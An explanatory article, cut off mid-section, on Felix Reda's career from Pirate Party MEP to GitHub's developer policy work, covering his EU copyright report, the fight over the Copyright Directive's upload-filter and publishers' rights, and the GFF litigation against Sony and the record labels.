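# Felix Reda: from Pirate Party member of the European Parliament to developer policy at GitHub

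## Who is Felix Reda, and how did he reach the European Parliament?

Felix Reda, born in Bonn in 1986, is a German specialist in digital policy, best known for his work on European copyright law. He sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2019, where he wrote the Parliament's 2015 report on copyright and later fought parts of the Copyright Directive that the EU adopted in 2019. That year he became a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University. In 2020 he joined the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, "Society for Civil Rights"), a German strategic litigation organisation, which brings or supports selected court cases to clarify or change the law for everyone. He led its work on copyright, including the control © project. Since March 2024 he has worked for GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and share code, and is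 now its Senior Director of Developer Policy.

"Senior" is a recent addition to his title. His author page on the company's blog, GitHub's *Felix Reda*, still lists him as Director. FOSDEM's *Felix Reda*, a speaker biography for the open source conference held in Brussels at the end of January and start of February 2026, gives the newer title. In July 2026 Reda still listed GitHub as his employer on social media. He also serves on the boards of the GFF and of the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit that works for open data and public access to government information.

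Reda's first party was the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which he joined at 16. He left six years later, "amidst the debate on internet blocking", according to his parliamentary biography. In 2009 the SPD governed Germany with the Christian Democrats, and their coalition passed a law that required internet providers to block websites with child abuse imagery, using a list kept by the federal police. Opponents argued that blocking left the material on the servers, where anyone with a little skill could still reach it, and that a later government could put other content on a secret list. The issue suited the Pirate Party, a small new party focused almost entirely on the internet, and Reda was one of many who joined it that year.

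Reda studied political and communication science at the University of Mainz, where he took a master's degree. He rose through the youth organisations, chairing the Young Pirates from 2010 to 2012 and helping to found the Young Pirates of Europe in 2013. By the time the party published its campaign paper, Piratenpartei's *Kaperbrief* (2014), he also chaired the European organisation. In January 2014, aged 27, he won first place on the party's list for the European election. German voters choose a party list in that election rather than individual candidates, and each party's seats go to its candidates in list order. The Pirates could hope for only one seat, so any place below first offered little chance of election.

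### What the Pirates wanted from copyright

The first Pirate Party started in Sweden in 2006, and the German one followed within the year. They took their name from the entertainment industry's word for people who copy films and music without permission. Copyright gives the author of a work, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over copying and publishing it. In the EU, this control lasts until seventy years after the author's death. Copyright exceptions allow some uses without the rightsholder's permission, so a critic can, for example, quote a few lines of a novel. These rules affected few people when copying took a printing press. But computers make copies all the time, so laws written for publishers came to apply to ordinary people, including teenagers at home. The Pirates thought the law should change to fit what people were doing.

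In its 2014 campaign flyer, the Piratenpartei (2014) complained that nobody understands why new series arrive months late or why a video is unavailable in their country. It wanted a copyright law adapted to the internet and more freedom in handling digital works. That July, Reda applied the complaint to the EU as a whole in an interview with a Brussels magazine, published as Lewis (2014), *Pirate Party to focus on 'social consequences' of digital revolution*. He said that services such as Spotify and Netflix had to deal with 28 licensing schemes and 28 sets of rules, one for each country then in the EU, and that people in Austria could not get a lot of publicly produced material online. He proposed a single European copyright system. He called himself "a classic pirate" for making this his main issue, though a single system would be at least as useful to Netflix as to its viewers, and the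 interview did not mention free downloads, the cause behind the party's name.

In *The World Is Changing* (2014), a speech in Brussels at the founding of the European Pirate Party, Reda argued that the digital revolution would go deeper than the industrial one. He said the industrial revolution had produced a political movement that kept the powerful from taking all the benefits of new technology, and asked who would play that role now. He must have meant the labour movement, which gave rise to the SPD, the party he had left five years earlier.

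By then the Pirates' best years in Germany were over. They had won 8.9 percent in the Berlin state election of September 2011, and by May 2012 they sat in four state parliaments. Their appeal went beyond copyright. The party held its meetings in the open and let members work out policy online, and it seems to have drawn many people who were simply tired of the established parties. Such voters are easily lost, and the Pirates had few settled positions outside digital policy, while their leaders fought each other in public, often on Twitter. In the federal election of September 2013 they took 2.2 percent. Their programme had also spread far beyond digital policy. Millar (2014), reporting on the January convention for a basic income network, listed an unconditional basic income for all of Europe among their key policies.

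The Pirates declined even though their issues had never been more prominent. Lewis remarked that the outgoing European Parliament had spent much of its term on ACTA, a treaty against counterfeiting and online piracy that it rejected in 2012, and on the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Perhaps the larger parties had by then learned to talk about the internet themselves.

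### One seat for 1.4 percent

When the Pirates drew up their list in January 2014, German law still required a party to win 3 percent of the vote to enter the European Parliament, more than they had won the previous September. They had joined several other small parties, from the centrist Free Voters to the far-right NPD, in suing against the rule, the South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported. The suit succeeded on 26 February, three months before the election.

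In 2011 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court annulled the 5 percent threshold for the 2009 European election, and in 2013 the German parliament replaced it with a 3 percent threshold. The court struck that down too, for reasons it gave in *Three-percent electoral threshold in the law governing European elections unconstitutional* (2014). Under proportional representation, every vote should have the same influence on who sits in parliament. A threshold cancels votes for any party below it, so the state needs a weighty reason for having one. The national parliament has such a reason, because a government depends on a stable majority there. The European Parliament doesn't keep a government in office in that sense and forms its majorities from one vote to the next, and the judges saw no reliable evidence that a few more small parties would stop it working. They added that its political groups,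 the cross-border alliances in which most members sit, could take in the newcomers.

Three of the eight judges dissented. Justice Müller wrote that the majority demanded too much proof of harm and should have left that forecast to the legislature. He also pointed out that in every member state except Spain a party needed at least 3 percent of the vote to win a seat, either by law or because the country had fewer seats to fill. The ruling therefore let German parties win seats with a share of the vote that would have been too small in almost any other member state.

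Germany had 96 seats, so one seat corresponded to about 1.04 percent of the vote. The Pirates' 1.4 percent came to roughly 1.3 seats, which the German method rounded to one, the nearest whole number. Because of this rounding, a party can win its first seat with little more than half of that 1.04 percent. The Federal Returning Officer's *Final result* (2014) lists one seat for the satirical party Die PARTEI, with 0.6 percent, and none for the Republicans, a far-right party, with 0.4 percent. Seven parties won a single seat each, and a 3 percent threshold would have kept out all seven.

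The Pirates' share had grown since the European election of 2009, when they took 0.9 percent and won no seats. With the same rounding, 0.9 percent would have been enough for a seat in 2009 too. Reda owed his place to the court at least as much as to any new support from voters.

In Sweden, by contrast, the Pirates fell from 7.1 percent to 2.2 and lost both their seats, according to early results in The Register's *Pirate Party runs aground in European Parliamentary elections* (2014). The Finnish Pirates took 0.7 percent, even with Peter Sunde, a founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, as a candidate. That left Reda as the only Pirate in the 751-seat Parliament. The German party kept its one seat in 2019 and lost it in 2024 with 0.5 percent, as the news site netzpolitik.org reported in *German Pirates will not re-enter EU Parliament*.

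### What a lone member gains from a group

The European Parliament shares out most of its work through political groups. In Reda's term, forming one took at least 25 members from a quarter of the EU's countries. A group gets staff, money and speaking time, and it has a claim to a share of the committee seats and of the reports that committees write. A member outside the groups can vote but seldom gets a law to work on. According to *Felix REDA*, his official profile on the Parliament's website, a question for oral answer with debate has to come from a committee, a group or 5 percent of the members, which is 38 of 751.

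Reda spent the weeks after the election choosing a parliamentary group, and used a podcast in German and English to ask members of the Pirate movement in and outside Germany for advice. He chose Greens/EFA, which joins the Green parties with the European Free Alliance, a group of parties representing regions and stateless nations such as Catalonia. On his website, where that June's posts lead up to Reda (2014), *RD001*, he described the decision as continuing the work of the Swedish Pirates, who had sat in the same group.

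The terms resembled those given to the Swedish Pirate Christian Engström when he joined Greens/EFA after the 2009 election. The group announced that he would have independent status and would support its position wherever the Pirate Party had no agenda of its own. This appealed to both sides because the Greens gained a vote on issues like fisheries and farm subsidies, while Engström gained colleagues and a way into the committees on the few issues he had come to Brussels to work on.

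On 17 June 2014 Greens/EFA (2014) welcomed Reda as one of four new independent members and named him a vice-president of the group. His task was to help integrate the independents from new parties into the group's work, and he kept the post for all five years. He also took a full seat on the Legal Affairs Committee, which is responsible for copyright, and substitute seats on the committees for the internal market and for petitions. In 2018 he added a full seat on the committee for industry and research. By the end of the term he was the group's coordinator on the internal market committee, responsible for organising the group's work there, according to Greens/EFA's *Felix Reda* (2019). Joining the group served him well as a 27-year-old newcomer with no party colleagues in Parliament. In his case, the judges in Karlsruhe were right to expect that the groups would absorb such members.

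The seat on Legal Affairs mattered most of these posts because of the way the EU makes law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, can both amend it, and normally both must agree before it becomes law. In copyright the result is usually a directive, an EU law that each member state must turn into national law, often within two years. A directive sets the aim but leaves the wording, and sometimes real choices, to the national parliaments. The EU's 2001 copyright directive listed exceptions and made nearly all of them optional, so a use could be lawful in one country and an infringement in another. Much of the patchwork Reda complained about to Lewis came from that directive.

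Inside the Parliament each text goes to a committee, which appoints one member as rapporteur to draft its report and negotiate the text. The rapporteur can consult experts and interested parties, and then works out compromise amendments with the shadow rapporteurs, whom the other groups assign to follow the file. The committee then votes and passes the report to the full Parliament. The majority can rewrite any of it, but everyone has to start from the rapporteur's draft. In its article on the 2024 election, netzpolitik.org observed that a single member can have a lot of power in Brussels when the right files come along. Reda got such a file within five months, when he became rapporteur for the Parliament's review of the 2001 directive in November 2014.

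He left the Pirate Party in March 2019, two months before the next European election, because a candidate accused of sexual harassment was still on its list. In an interview the following week, EURACTIV's *EU Parliament failed to address sexual harassment, says outgoing Pirate Party star*, he said that the party had not done everything it could and that he did not want his work on copyright to help the candidate win a seat. Before Reda left, the party's lead candidate had said in Breyer (2019), *Information on the German Pirate Party's list of candidates*, that the party had asked the electoral committee to remove the accused candidate, that the committee had refused, and that German law has no provision for candidates to resign.

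## What did Reda change in EU copyright law, and what did he fail to stop?

Reda's review of the 2001 directive could not itself change the law. It was an own-initiative report, which the Parliament uses to tell the Commission what it wants before any bill exists. The Commission can ignore such reports, as Full Fact's *The EU, the Gherkin and 'freedom of panorama'* (2015) explained. But the Commission had promised a copyright proposal for 2015, so Reda was writing when it was most likely to listen.

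Reda's *Draft report on the implementation of Directive 2001/29/EC* (January 2015) proposed making every exception in the directive mandatory. He argued that this would not harm rightsholders, because international treaties already confine exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. This argument overlooks that where a country has chosen not to adopt an exception, rightsholders may be earning money from the uses it would permit.

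Reda also wanted to shorten copyright throughout the EU from 70 years after the author's death to 50, which is all that the Berne Convention, the main international treaty, requires. National additions made it hard to work out when protection ended. France, for instance, adds thirty years for authors who died in its service in wartime, so a library has to find out whether an author died this way before it can tell when the copyright expires.

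Teachers and researchers would get a broad exception that also covered learning outside schools and universities. Anyone with permission to read a text could run text and data mining (TDM) on it, an automated analysis that usually requires copying the text. Reda added an "open norm", a flexible clause for uses nobody had yet thought of, and asked for a stronger bargaining position for authors and performers in contracts with publishers and other companies. In the long run he wanted the single European copyright he had described to Lewis the year before.

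Reda published a list of the 86 meeting requests about copyright that lobbyists had sent him since his election. SACD, the French society that collects royalties for playwrights and film-makers, called the draft unacceptable. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German artists' associations, broadly welcomed it, perhaps because of the passage on contracts. Amelia Andersdotter, who had sat in the Parliament for the Swedish Pirates until 2014, found it too timid. It did not legalise file sharing, the goal for which many Pirates had joined the party.

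When the Legal Affairs Committee first debated the draft in February, most of Reda's colleagues had the opposite complaint, that it favoured users too much at rightsholders' expense, as Agence Europe's *Copyright* (2015) reported. The left-wing group GUE/NGL worried instead that harmonised rules would mostly help large firms such as Google.

### What the Parliament left of the draft

Members tabled more than 550 amendments. Reda spent the spring merging many of them into compromises with the other groups' shadow rapporteurs, and on 16 June 2015 the committee dealt with them all in 50 minutes, according to *Reda report adopted 23 v 2 in legal committee* (2015) by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The report passed 23–2, but by then the compromises had removed most of what the majority disliked. The full Parliament adopted the text in July, and Reda (2015) later posted it on his website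 with notes on where each paragraph came from.

| Subject | Reda's draft, January 2015 | Parliament's resolution, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Make all of them mandatory | Examine minimum standards; consider making certain exceptions mandatory to protect fundamental rights |
| Length of protection | No longer than the Berne standard | No further extension |
| Text and data mining | Allow for all purposes | "Properly assess" allowing it for research |
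| Education and research | Cover any such activity, including non-formal education | Cover accredited activities linked to a recognised institution |
| Library e-books | Mandatory exception for lending | Assess an exception, with payment to authors |
| Quoting film and video | Include in the quotation exception | No mention |
| Authors' contracts | Improve authors' position | Improve it, and consider returning rights to authors after a reasonable period |

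Parliament strengthened only the demand on authors' contracts. Parliament also added that a work in the public domain (free of copyright) should stay there after a museum or library digitises it, and said that contracts should not be able to cancel a copyright exception.

After the vote, Reda announced that Parliament had for the first time demanded mandatory minimum standards for users' rights. This overstated the text, which mostly asked the Commission to examine and consider such standards. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, complained in *European Parliament adopts Reda report, fails to demand real copyright reform* (2015) that the compromise did not treat even core user rights as mandatory.

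### Freedom of panorama

The committee reversed the meaning of one paragraph of the draft. Most EU countries have a copyright exception called freedom of panorama, which lets anyone publish a picture of a building or sculpture that stands permanently in a public place. In the others, the architect or sculptor can demand a licence for as long as the copyright lasts. Reda had asked for the exception in every member state, but the committee voted that commercial use of such pictures should always need the rightsholder's permission.

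The amendment came from Jean-Marie Cavada, a French Liberal and his group's shadow rapporteur. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the Socialists supplied most of the votes for it. *The bitter fight for Freedom of Panorama* (Seymat, 2015) reports that Cavada accused Reda of helping "US monopolies such as Facebook, or Wikipedia" to escape paying copyright. France had no freedom of panorama exception in 2015. In WIRED's *A German pirate just saved our right to take public selfies*, Reda said that French collecting societies earned millions from licences and that one of them had a contract with YouTube.

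Reda answered that "commercial" use could include sharing a picture without earning anything from it. Someone who uploads a holiday picture to Facebook accepts terms that let Facebook use it commercially, and promises to have cleared the rights. If the picture showed a building, that person would have to find out whether the architect had died more than 70 years ago and, if not, who owned the rights and what a licence cost. Wikipedia accepts only pictures that others may also use commercially, so it would have to delete its photographs of modern buildings and public art across the EU.

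His reading of the amendment was fair, but the danger was less immediate than the campaign made it seem. Even if the Parliament had kept the paragraph, the Commission could have ignored it, and any new law would have taken years.

The campaign still grew quickly. Before the committee vote, James Heald, a Londoner, had sent his local MEP, Mary Honeyball, two books about London's monuments to show her what the exception made possible. Honeyball was the Socialists' shadow rapporteur, but her group still voted for the amendment. After the vote, Nico Trinkhaus, a travel photographer in Berlin, started a petition that gathered 460,000 signatures in two weeks. Wikipedia put warning banners on its pages.

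On 2 July Cavada asked his colleagues to vote against his own amendment. His office said he had only wanted each country to remain free to choose, and that the amendment was no longer needed as a counterbalance because Reda's proposal was gone. A day later Günther Oettinger, the commissioner responsible for copyright, said the Commission would not take the freedom away.

On 9 July the full Parliament rejected the restriction by 502 votes to 40, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Freedom of Panorama 2015* (2015). An amendment to restore Reda's original idea, tabled by the Dutch Liberal Marietje Schaake from Cavada's group, lost by 228 to 303. More than half a million signatures had therefore preserved the existing mix of national rules, under which a photograph could still be legal in Germany and need a licence in France.

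The same day, Parliament adopted the whole report by 445 votes to 65, with 32 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Parliament adopts watered down version of Reda report*, 2015). Parliament also rejected a proposal from German conservatives that would have opened the way to a special right for press publishers. Reda said this "should be the final blow" to the idea.

Two other paragraphs mattered more in the long run, and Reda had opposed both. In one, the Parliament suggested reviewing online platforms' liability for copyright infringement. In the other, it asked for solutions to "the displacement of value from content to services", a phrase from Cavada and three EPP members. The resolution, known as the Reda report, thus contained an early call for the law he spent the next four years fighting.

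### What the Copyright Directive says

A week after the vote on press publishers, however, Oettinger said he was studying Spain's version of the publishers' right for a future proposal, according to European Sources Online's *Copyright reform* (2015). The Commission included the right in its draft of the Copyright Directive, published in September 2016. Reda now followed the file as shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, took over as rapporteur in 2017.

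The publishers' right became Article 15 (Article 11 in the drafts). It lets newspapers and magazines forbid online services such as news aggregators to reproduce their articles, or charge them for it, for two years after publication; the Commission had wanted twenty. The right doesn't cover links, individual words, "very short extracts", or private and non-commercial uses by individuals. Journalists must get a share of the income. Publishers argued that aggregators earned money from their reporting while many readers never clicked through. Without a right of their own, publishers also had to prove that they held the rights to each article before they could sue. Reda pointed to Germany and Spain, which already had such laws. In Spain, Google had closed Google News.

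Articles 3 and 4, on text and data mining, are much closer to what Reda had asked for. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine any work they can lawfully access for scientific research, and contracts cannot override this right. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. The Commission had proposed only the research exception, and Article 4 was added during the negotiations. Few people in the street protests talked about Article 4, but AI developers later relied on it.

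Other points from the 2015 resolution appear in the Directive. Faithful copies of public domain artworks stay in the public domain, teachers can use works online across borders, and authors can take back rights that a publisher leaves unused. It is hard to tell how much of this was Reda's doing. Researchers and librarians had long campaigned for a mining exception, and Britain already had one for non-commercial research. The Directive did not include freedom of panorama.

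### Article 17 and upload filters

Until then, a platform was generally not liable for its users' uploads as long as it removed an infringing file once it learned of it. Rightsholders had a serious complaint. A songwriter could have a video taken down and find another copy the next day, and the platform could sell advertising next to both. The system also distorted the price of a licence. A label could refuse a bad deal from Spotify, which cannot offer a song without a licence, but if it refused YouTube's terms, its music would probably be there anyway. The record industry's federation estimated that Spotify had paid labels about 20 dollars per user in 2015 and YouTube less than one dollar.

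Article 17 (Article 13 in the drafts) reverses the starting position. A platform that organises and promotes large amounts of uploaded works for profit is now itself responsible for making them public, and needs a licence. If it has none, it escapes liability only by showing that it did three things:

1. It made "best efforts" to get a licence.
2. It made best efforts to keep specific works off the service, once rightsholders had supplied the necessary information about them.
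3. It removed infringing copies quickly after a notice and made best efforts to stop them from coming back.

Young, small platforms have lighter duties. The article does not apply at all to non-profit encyclopedias or platforms for developing open source software, so Wikipedia and GitHub are both exempt.

The article does not contain the word "filter", as its supporters often pointed out. But users upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute, too much for any staff to watch. To keep a particular song off the service, a platform has to compare each new file with a database of protected works, which is what upload filters do.

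Reda made his main objections before the bill existed. In 2015 he warned WIRED that more liability would push platforms to screen what people post and to block lawful material "to err on the side of caution". Software can detect thirty seconds of a film in a video, but it can't reliably distinguish a review or parody from a pirated copy. He also expected the cost of filtering systems to strengthen the largest companies, since YouTube already had one and a new competitor would have to build or buy its own.

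The final text includes safeguards meant to meet the first objection. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, users can complain and have a person review the decision, and the exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche become mandatory on these services. Defenders could add that YouTube had been filtering for years without these duties to its users. But the filter acts at upload, while a complaint may take days, and by then a joke about last night's television debate has lost most of its value.

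### The votes and the protests

In June 2018 the Legal Affairs Committee approved a version with both disputed articles. Opponents forced a vote in the full Parliament and won it on 5 July by 318 to 278, with 31 abstentions, which allowed members to reopen the text. This was Reda's biggest success against the Directive, but it lasted only ten weeks.

On 12 September the Parliament adopted its position by 438 votes to 226, with 39 abstentions. *European Parliament adopts position on Copyright Directive* (2018), from CREATe, the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, gives separate counts for the disputed articles: 393 to 279 for the press publishers' right and 366 to 297 for the platform rules. Both articles kept most of their original language.

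Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council settled the final text on 13 February 2019. The committee approved it that month by 16 votes to 9. Reda and two German Social Democrats were among those who voted against it. Voss said that "freedom of expression is not touched", and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance called the result a positive and historic signal to authors, according to CREATe's *JURI approves copyright reform text*.

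By March the petition against Article 13 had passed five million signatures, which Reda called the biggest in EU history. On the last weekend before the vote, demonstrators marched in cities across Europe, many of them in Germany. He estimated that there were up to 200,000 demonstrators, while lower estimates were around 100,000. Many were young people who watched YouTube or made videos for it. Google lobbied hard against the article, and some supporters of the Directive dismissed the protest as Google's work, but lobbying hardly explains why so many people marched.

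On 26 March the Parliament first voted 317 to 312 against considering amendments, a step that would have allowed separate votes on Articles 11 and 13. CREATe's *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote* reported that thirteen members then said they had pressed the wrong button after a late change in the voting order, and that ten of them had meant to vote yes. That was enough to reverse the result, but members can correct only the record of their own vote, not the outcome.

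The mistake took away Reda's best chance to remove Article 13, though he might have lost anyway. Opponents would still have needed a majority to delete the article, which Parliament had backed by a margin of 69 votes the previous September. Parliament passed the Directive unamended by 348 votes to 274.

The Council still had to approve the Directive, and did so on 15 April at a meeting of agriculture ministers, since any formation of the Council can approve a text that governments have already settled. Without Germany, the countries in favour would have represented too little of the EU's population to reach the required majority. Germany voted yes and attached a statement that it wanted to avoid upload filters where possible. Member states had until June 2021 to write the Directive into national law. Poland challenged Article 17 at the EU's Court of Justice.

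### Security audits for open source software

Reda had an easier time with the EU budget. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of the world's websites used and only a few people maintained. Reda and the Swedish Green Max Andersson proposed that the EU look for such flaws in open source software, which is licensed for anyone to use, study, change and share. Early in 2015 Reda announced that he had raised €1 million for security. The project, EU-FOSSA, first audited the Apache web server and the password manager KeePass and found no critical flaws in either. A second phase produced more by offering outsiders rewards, up to €851,000 in all from January 2019, for finding flaws in fifteen programs. Participants found several security holes that were then fixed in PuTTY, a tool for logging in to remote computers, and the next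 version of the media player VLC fixed more flaws than any release before it. However, such rewards go mainly to the people who find flaws, while the volunteers who maintain the programs have to deal with the reports.

### Reda's own account

Before the vote in July 2015, Reda told the Parliament that his report was both a great step forward, because it recognised that users have rights, and a "tragically-missed opportunity". He complained that members could not even agree that people anywhere in the EU should be free to draw a caricature without permission (European Parliament, *Harmonisatie van bepaalde aspecten van het auteursrecht en de naburige rechten*, 2015). Four years later, Article 17 made the caricature exception mandatory on upload platforms, as a safeguard against the filters he had tried to prevent.

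When the Directive passed in March 2019, he called it a dark day for internet freedom and objected that members had refused even to consider changes. He was less gloomy by 2022, after the Court of Justice had upheld Article 17 but set limits on filtering. In "Our fight was not in vain", he wrote that he and his colleagues had spent years on improving the Commission's proposal, "but above all, on preventing the worst".

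## What did Reda do at Harvard and in the control © project?

In June 2019, shortly before Reda left the European Parliament, Creative Commons (2019), the organisation behind the free licences of that name, announced that he would be a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and its regulation. He would research fairer access to academic publications in a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, where he had earlier held a Director's Fellowship. By December he had returned to a subject he had worked on in Parliament. *To Unsafe Harbors* (2019), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard Law School, described his research as the regulation of online platforms, especially automated copyright enforcement.

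The same month, Reda published an essay for American readers, *Why Americans Should Worry About the New EU Copyright Rules*. He argued that EU internet law spreads because the EU writes it into trade agreements and because companies must follow it to reach 500 million customers. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, he doubted that Article 17 would do much for artists and expected the makers of filtering software to gain most. His closing warning, reprinted by Boing Boing (2019), was that entertainment companies would hold up the strictest version of Article 17 as a model for the United States. Senator Thom Tillis did publish a somewhat similar draft bill in December 2020, which would have made American platforms stop removed works from being uploaded again, but it never became law.

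Reda spent less than a year in America. In February 2020 he announced that he was returning to Berlin to work full-time on copyright, funded by the Shuttleworth Foundation, which supports work on open knowledge (Reda, 2020). He kept his Harvard fellowship. He feared that national parliaments would ignore the Directive's new rights for users unless someone defended them, and in April he joined the GFF to do so in court.

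### How the GFF picks a fight

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), founded in Berlin in 2015, relies on membership fees and donations and takes no government money. By its tenth anniversary it had conducted 104 cases, according to heise online's *10 years of Society for Civil Rights*. The GFF describes a typical case on its website. Germany's migration office routinely searched refugees' phones, the GFF went to court, and in February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court declared the practice unlawful.

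Such work starts with a legal question that the courts have not settled. The lawyers then need a person whose situation raises that question, because a German court will generally not hear an organisation that merely objects to a law. In copyright this person is often a defendant, since record companies sue far more often than people who share clips do. The GFF helps with lawyers and costs, and tries to bring the case before a court whose rulings other courts will follow. For EU copyright law this is ultimately the Court of Justice, to which German judges often refer questions. The risk is that a defeat can become a precedent for the other side.

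In *Introducing control ©*, Reda (2020) named the American civil rights movement and the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems as models. He also explained why new user rights might need lawsuits. In 2012 the EU had allowed libraries and museums to put "orphan works" (works whose rightsholders nobody can find) online after a "diligent search", but the law left unclear how much searching was enough. Eight years later, the institutions had registered just over 6,000 works in the whole EU.

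EDRi's *Control ©* (2020), a text by the GFF for a European network of digital rights groups, set out three aims:

- An implementation of the Copyright Directive that respects fundamental rights.
- Help for libraries, museums and archives that want to use the Directive's new rules on putting out-of-print works online.
- Legal clarity for researchers who want to make their work freely available but have had to sign their rights over to a publisher.

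Reda coordinated the project and explained it in public, while lawyers did the work in court. In an article for heritage institutions, he advised them to prepare for litigation together with partners such as the GFF.

### The study of Article 17

Poland had asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that require platforms to keep works off their services. The Court heard the case on 10 November 2020. Six days later, Reda, Selinger and Servatius (2020) sided with Poland in *Article 17 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*, a study for the GFF.

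EU law forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post, and Article 17 repeats the ban. But upload filters have to check every file. The Court had already rejected orders for music filters at Scarlet, an internet provider, and Netlog, a social network. Reda and colleagues concluded that Article 17 also required general monitoring. In their view, a duty to search all uploads for a particular work would be acceptable only if it covered specific uses that a court had already found illegal.

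They added that a rightsholder can get compensation later for a video that stayed up too long, while a user whose lawful post was blocked has no comparable remedy. They also thought the cost of complying could ruin small platforms. The German justice ministry had estimated that a platform with a turnover of one to two million euros would spend at least €175,000 a year on it, excluding licences.

The study went further than Poland's lawsuit required by rejecting the idea that a country could implement Article 17 without blocking any lawful uploads. This was hard to reconcile with the first aim of control ©, which was to get such an implementation, and Germany was about to attempt one.

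### The German law and the Polish case

The German law came into force on 1 August 2021. It introduced a category of "presumably lawful" uploads, which a platform must put online even if its filter finds a match. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of somebody else's work (pictures may be whole), combine it with other material, and be either very short or marked by the user as legal, for instance as a parody. "Very short" means up to 15 seconds of film or music, 160 characters of text or a picture file of 125 kilobytes. An earlier draft had allowed 20 seconds and 1,000 characters.

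If the rightsholder complains, the upload stays online until the platform has decided, which it must do within a week. But rightsholders whom the platform considers trustworthy can have an upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and it would seriously harm their sales. The platform also has to pay for the very short clips. Record companies were still unhappy, since 15 seconds is enough for the best part of a song.

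Reda had announced that the GFF would go to court if Germany followed France, whose draft law left out most of the user rights. The German law made a lawsuit unnecessary.

The Court of Justice dismissed Poland's action on 26 April 2022, but it accepted much of the case against Article 17. It found that large platforms have to check uploads in advance, and noted that nobody at the hearing could name a way to do this without automatic tools. It also found that this restricts freedom of expression, but held that the restriction was justified because it protects rightsholders' property and Article 17 keeps it within limits.

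The Court read those limits strictly. Platforms must make their best efforts for rightsholders, but they must ensure that users' lawful uploads stay available. They therefore may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. They also don't have to block an upload if they would first need to make their own legal assessment of whether it is an infringement. This is how the Court avoided the conclusion that Article 17 requires general monitoring. Users also have a right to complain, but it cannot replace these limits.

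Reda was therefore right that the article would make platforms use filters, but his legal argument was wrong, or at least unsuccessful. The study had described the safeguards as too vague to protect anyone, but the judges treated them as binding.

He also predicted that filters would block a lot of lawful material, which is harder to check. YouTube reported 722 million automated copyright claims worldwide for the first half of 2021. Users disputed fewer than 1 percent of them and won 60 percent of those disputes, so the system made at least 2.2 million mistakes. But most claims leave the video up and only redirect its advertising income. Disputes may be rare because the filter is usually right, or because people don't bother to object.

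The Court left it to the member states to put its limits into practice, and they have done so unevenly. Poland was the last to pass a law, in 2024. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Comparative Report on the National Implementations of Articles 15 & 17* covered 11 countries in 2022, and COMMUNIA's *Comparative Report on the National Implementations of Articles 15 & 17 CDSMD* (2024) covered 14 more. Many governments copied the Directive's promise that lawful uploads stay online without telling platforms how to recognise them. Germany and Austria were unusual in writing rules for this. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) still found only limited harmonisation of the mandatory exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. COMMUNIA, where Reda has also worked on upload filters, wants the Commission to address these problems in its review of the Directive, which could begin in June 2026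 at the earliest.

### Sony against Quad9

In two other cases, the GFF helped small internet services that record companies had sued. The first began when *The Bitter Truth*, an album by the rock band Evanescence, appeared on the music piracy site canna.to in March 2021, two weeks before its release. According to the judgment of the Regional Court of Leipzig (2023), Sony Music said it had tried to have the album removed, but the site named no owner and its hosting company did not reply. A courier could not deliver a letter to the hosting company's address in Lithuania, and the address of the company's Ukrainian contact was in a high-security area.

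Sony turned to Quad9, a Swiss foundation that runs a DNS resolver, a service that takes a website's name and looks up the numerical address a computer needs to find it. Quad9 stored none of the music and had no dealings with the site. The question was whether Quad9 was still liable if it kept giving out the address after Sony complained.

A court in Hamburg thought so and issued an interim injunction in 2021. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) and Quad9 wanted a full ruling on the principle, so they called on Sony to bring a regular lawsuit, according to the GFF's *Quad9 website blocking*. Sony sued in Leipzig and won a more drastic ruling in March 2023. The judge held that Quad9 had itself infringed Sony's copyright, because it played a central role in leading users to the album and had done nothing after Sony's letter. The judge also reasoned that Quad9 could block canna.to because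 it already blocked sites that spread malicious software, and was not worried about lawful material because almost everything on the site was illegal.

Reda objected that the ruling made a neutral service more strictly liable than social networks are under Article 17. This was a good point, because a social network can avoid liability if it makes its best efforts.

In December 2023 the appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Dresden (2023), dismissed Sony's claim and ordered it to pay the costs. The judges found that a resolver is even further removed from an infringement than an internet provider, which at least transmits the illegal files. They also found that the law protecting internet providers from liability covers resolvers, and that Quad9 did not lose this protection by voluntarily blocking malicious software. The court also thought that Sony had not tried hard enough to pursue the hosting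 company.

Quad9 acknowledged that a resolver might still have to block a site as a last resort, once a rightsholder has taken proper legal steps against the people closer to the infringement. The Dresden court did not allow a further appeal, which was good for Quad9 but made it less likely that Germany's highest civil court would settle the question for everyone. A month earlier, a Cologne court had reached a similar view in a case against the internet company Cloudflare. Quad9's victory was also expensive, and the Digital Freedom Fund's *Copyright enforcement by private parties against internet intermediaries* lists a grant of €75,194 for the case. On the day Quad9 announced its win, it also reported a new blocking demand from record companies in Italy.

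### The record labels against Uberspace

The GFF lost the other case, which was about youtube-dl, an open source program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. The program's code is on GitHub, but Uberspace, a small German hosting company, hosted its website, which linked to the code. In 2020 the American record industry association got GitHub to remove the program, but GitHub restored it after protests and legal advice. In early 2022 the German branches of Sony, Universal and Warner sued Uberspace.

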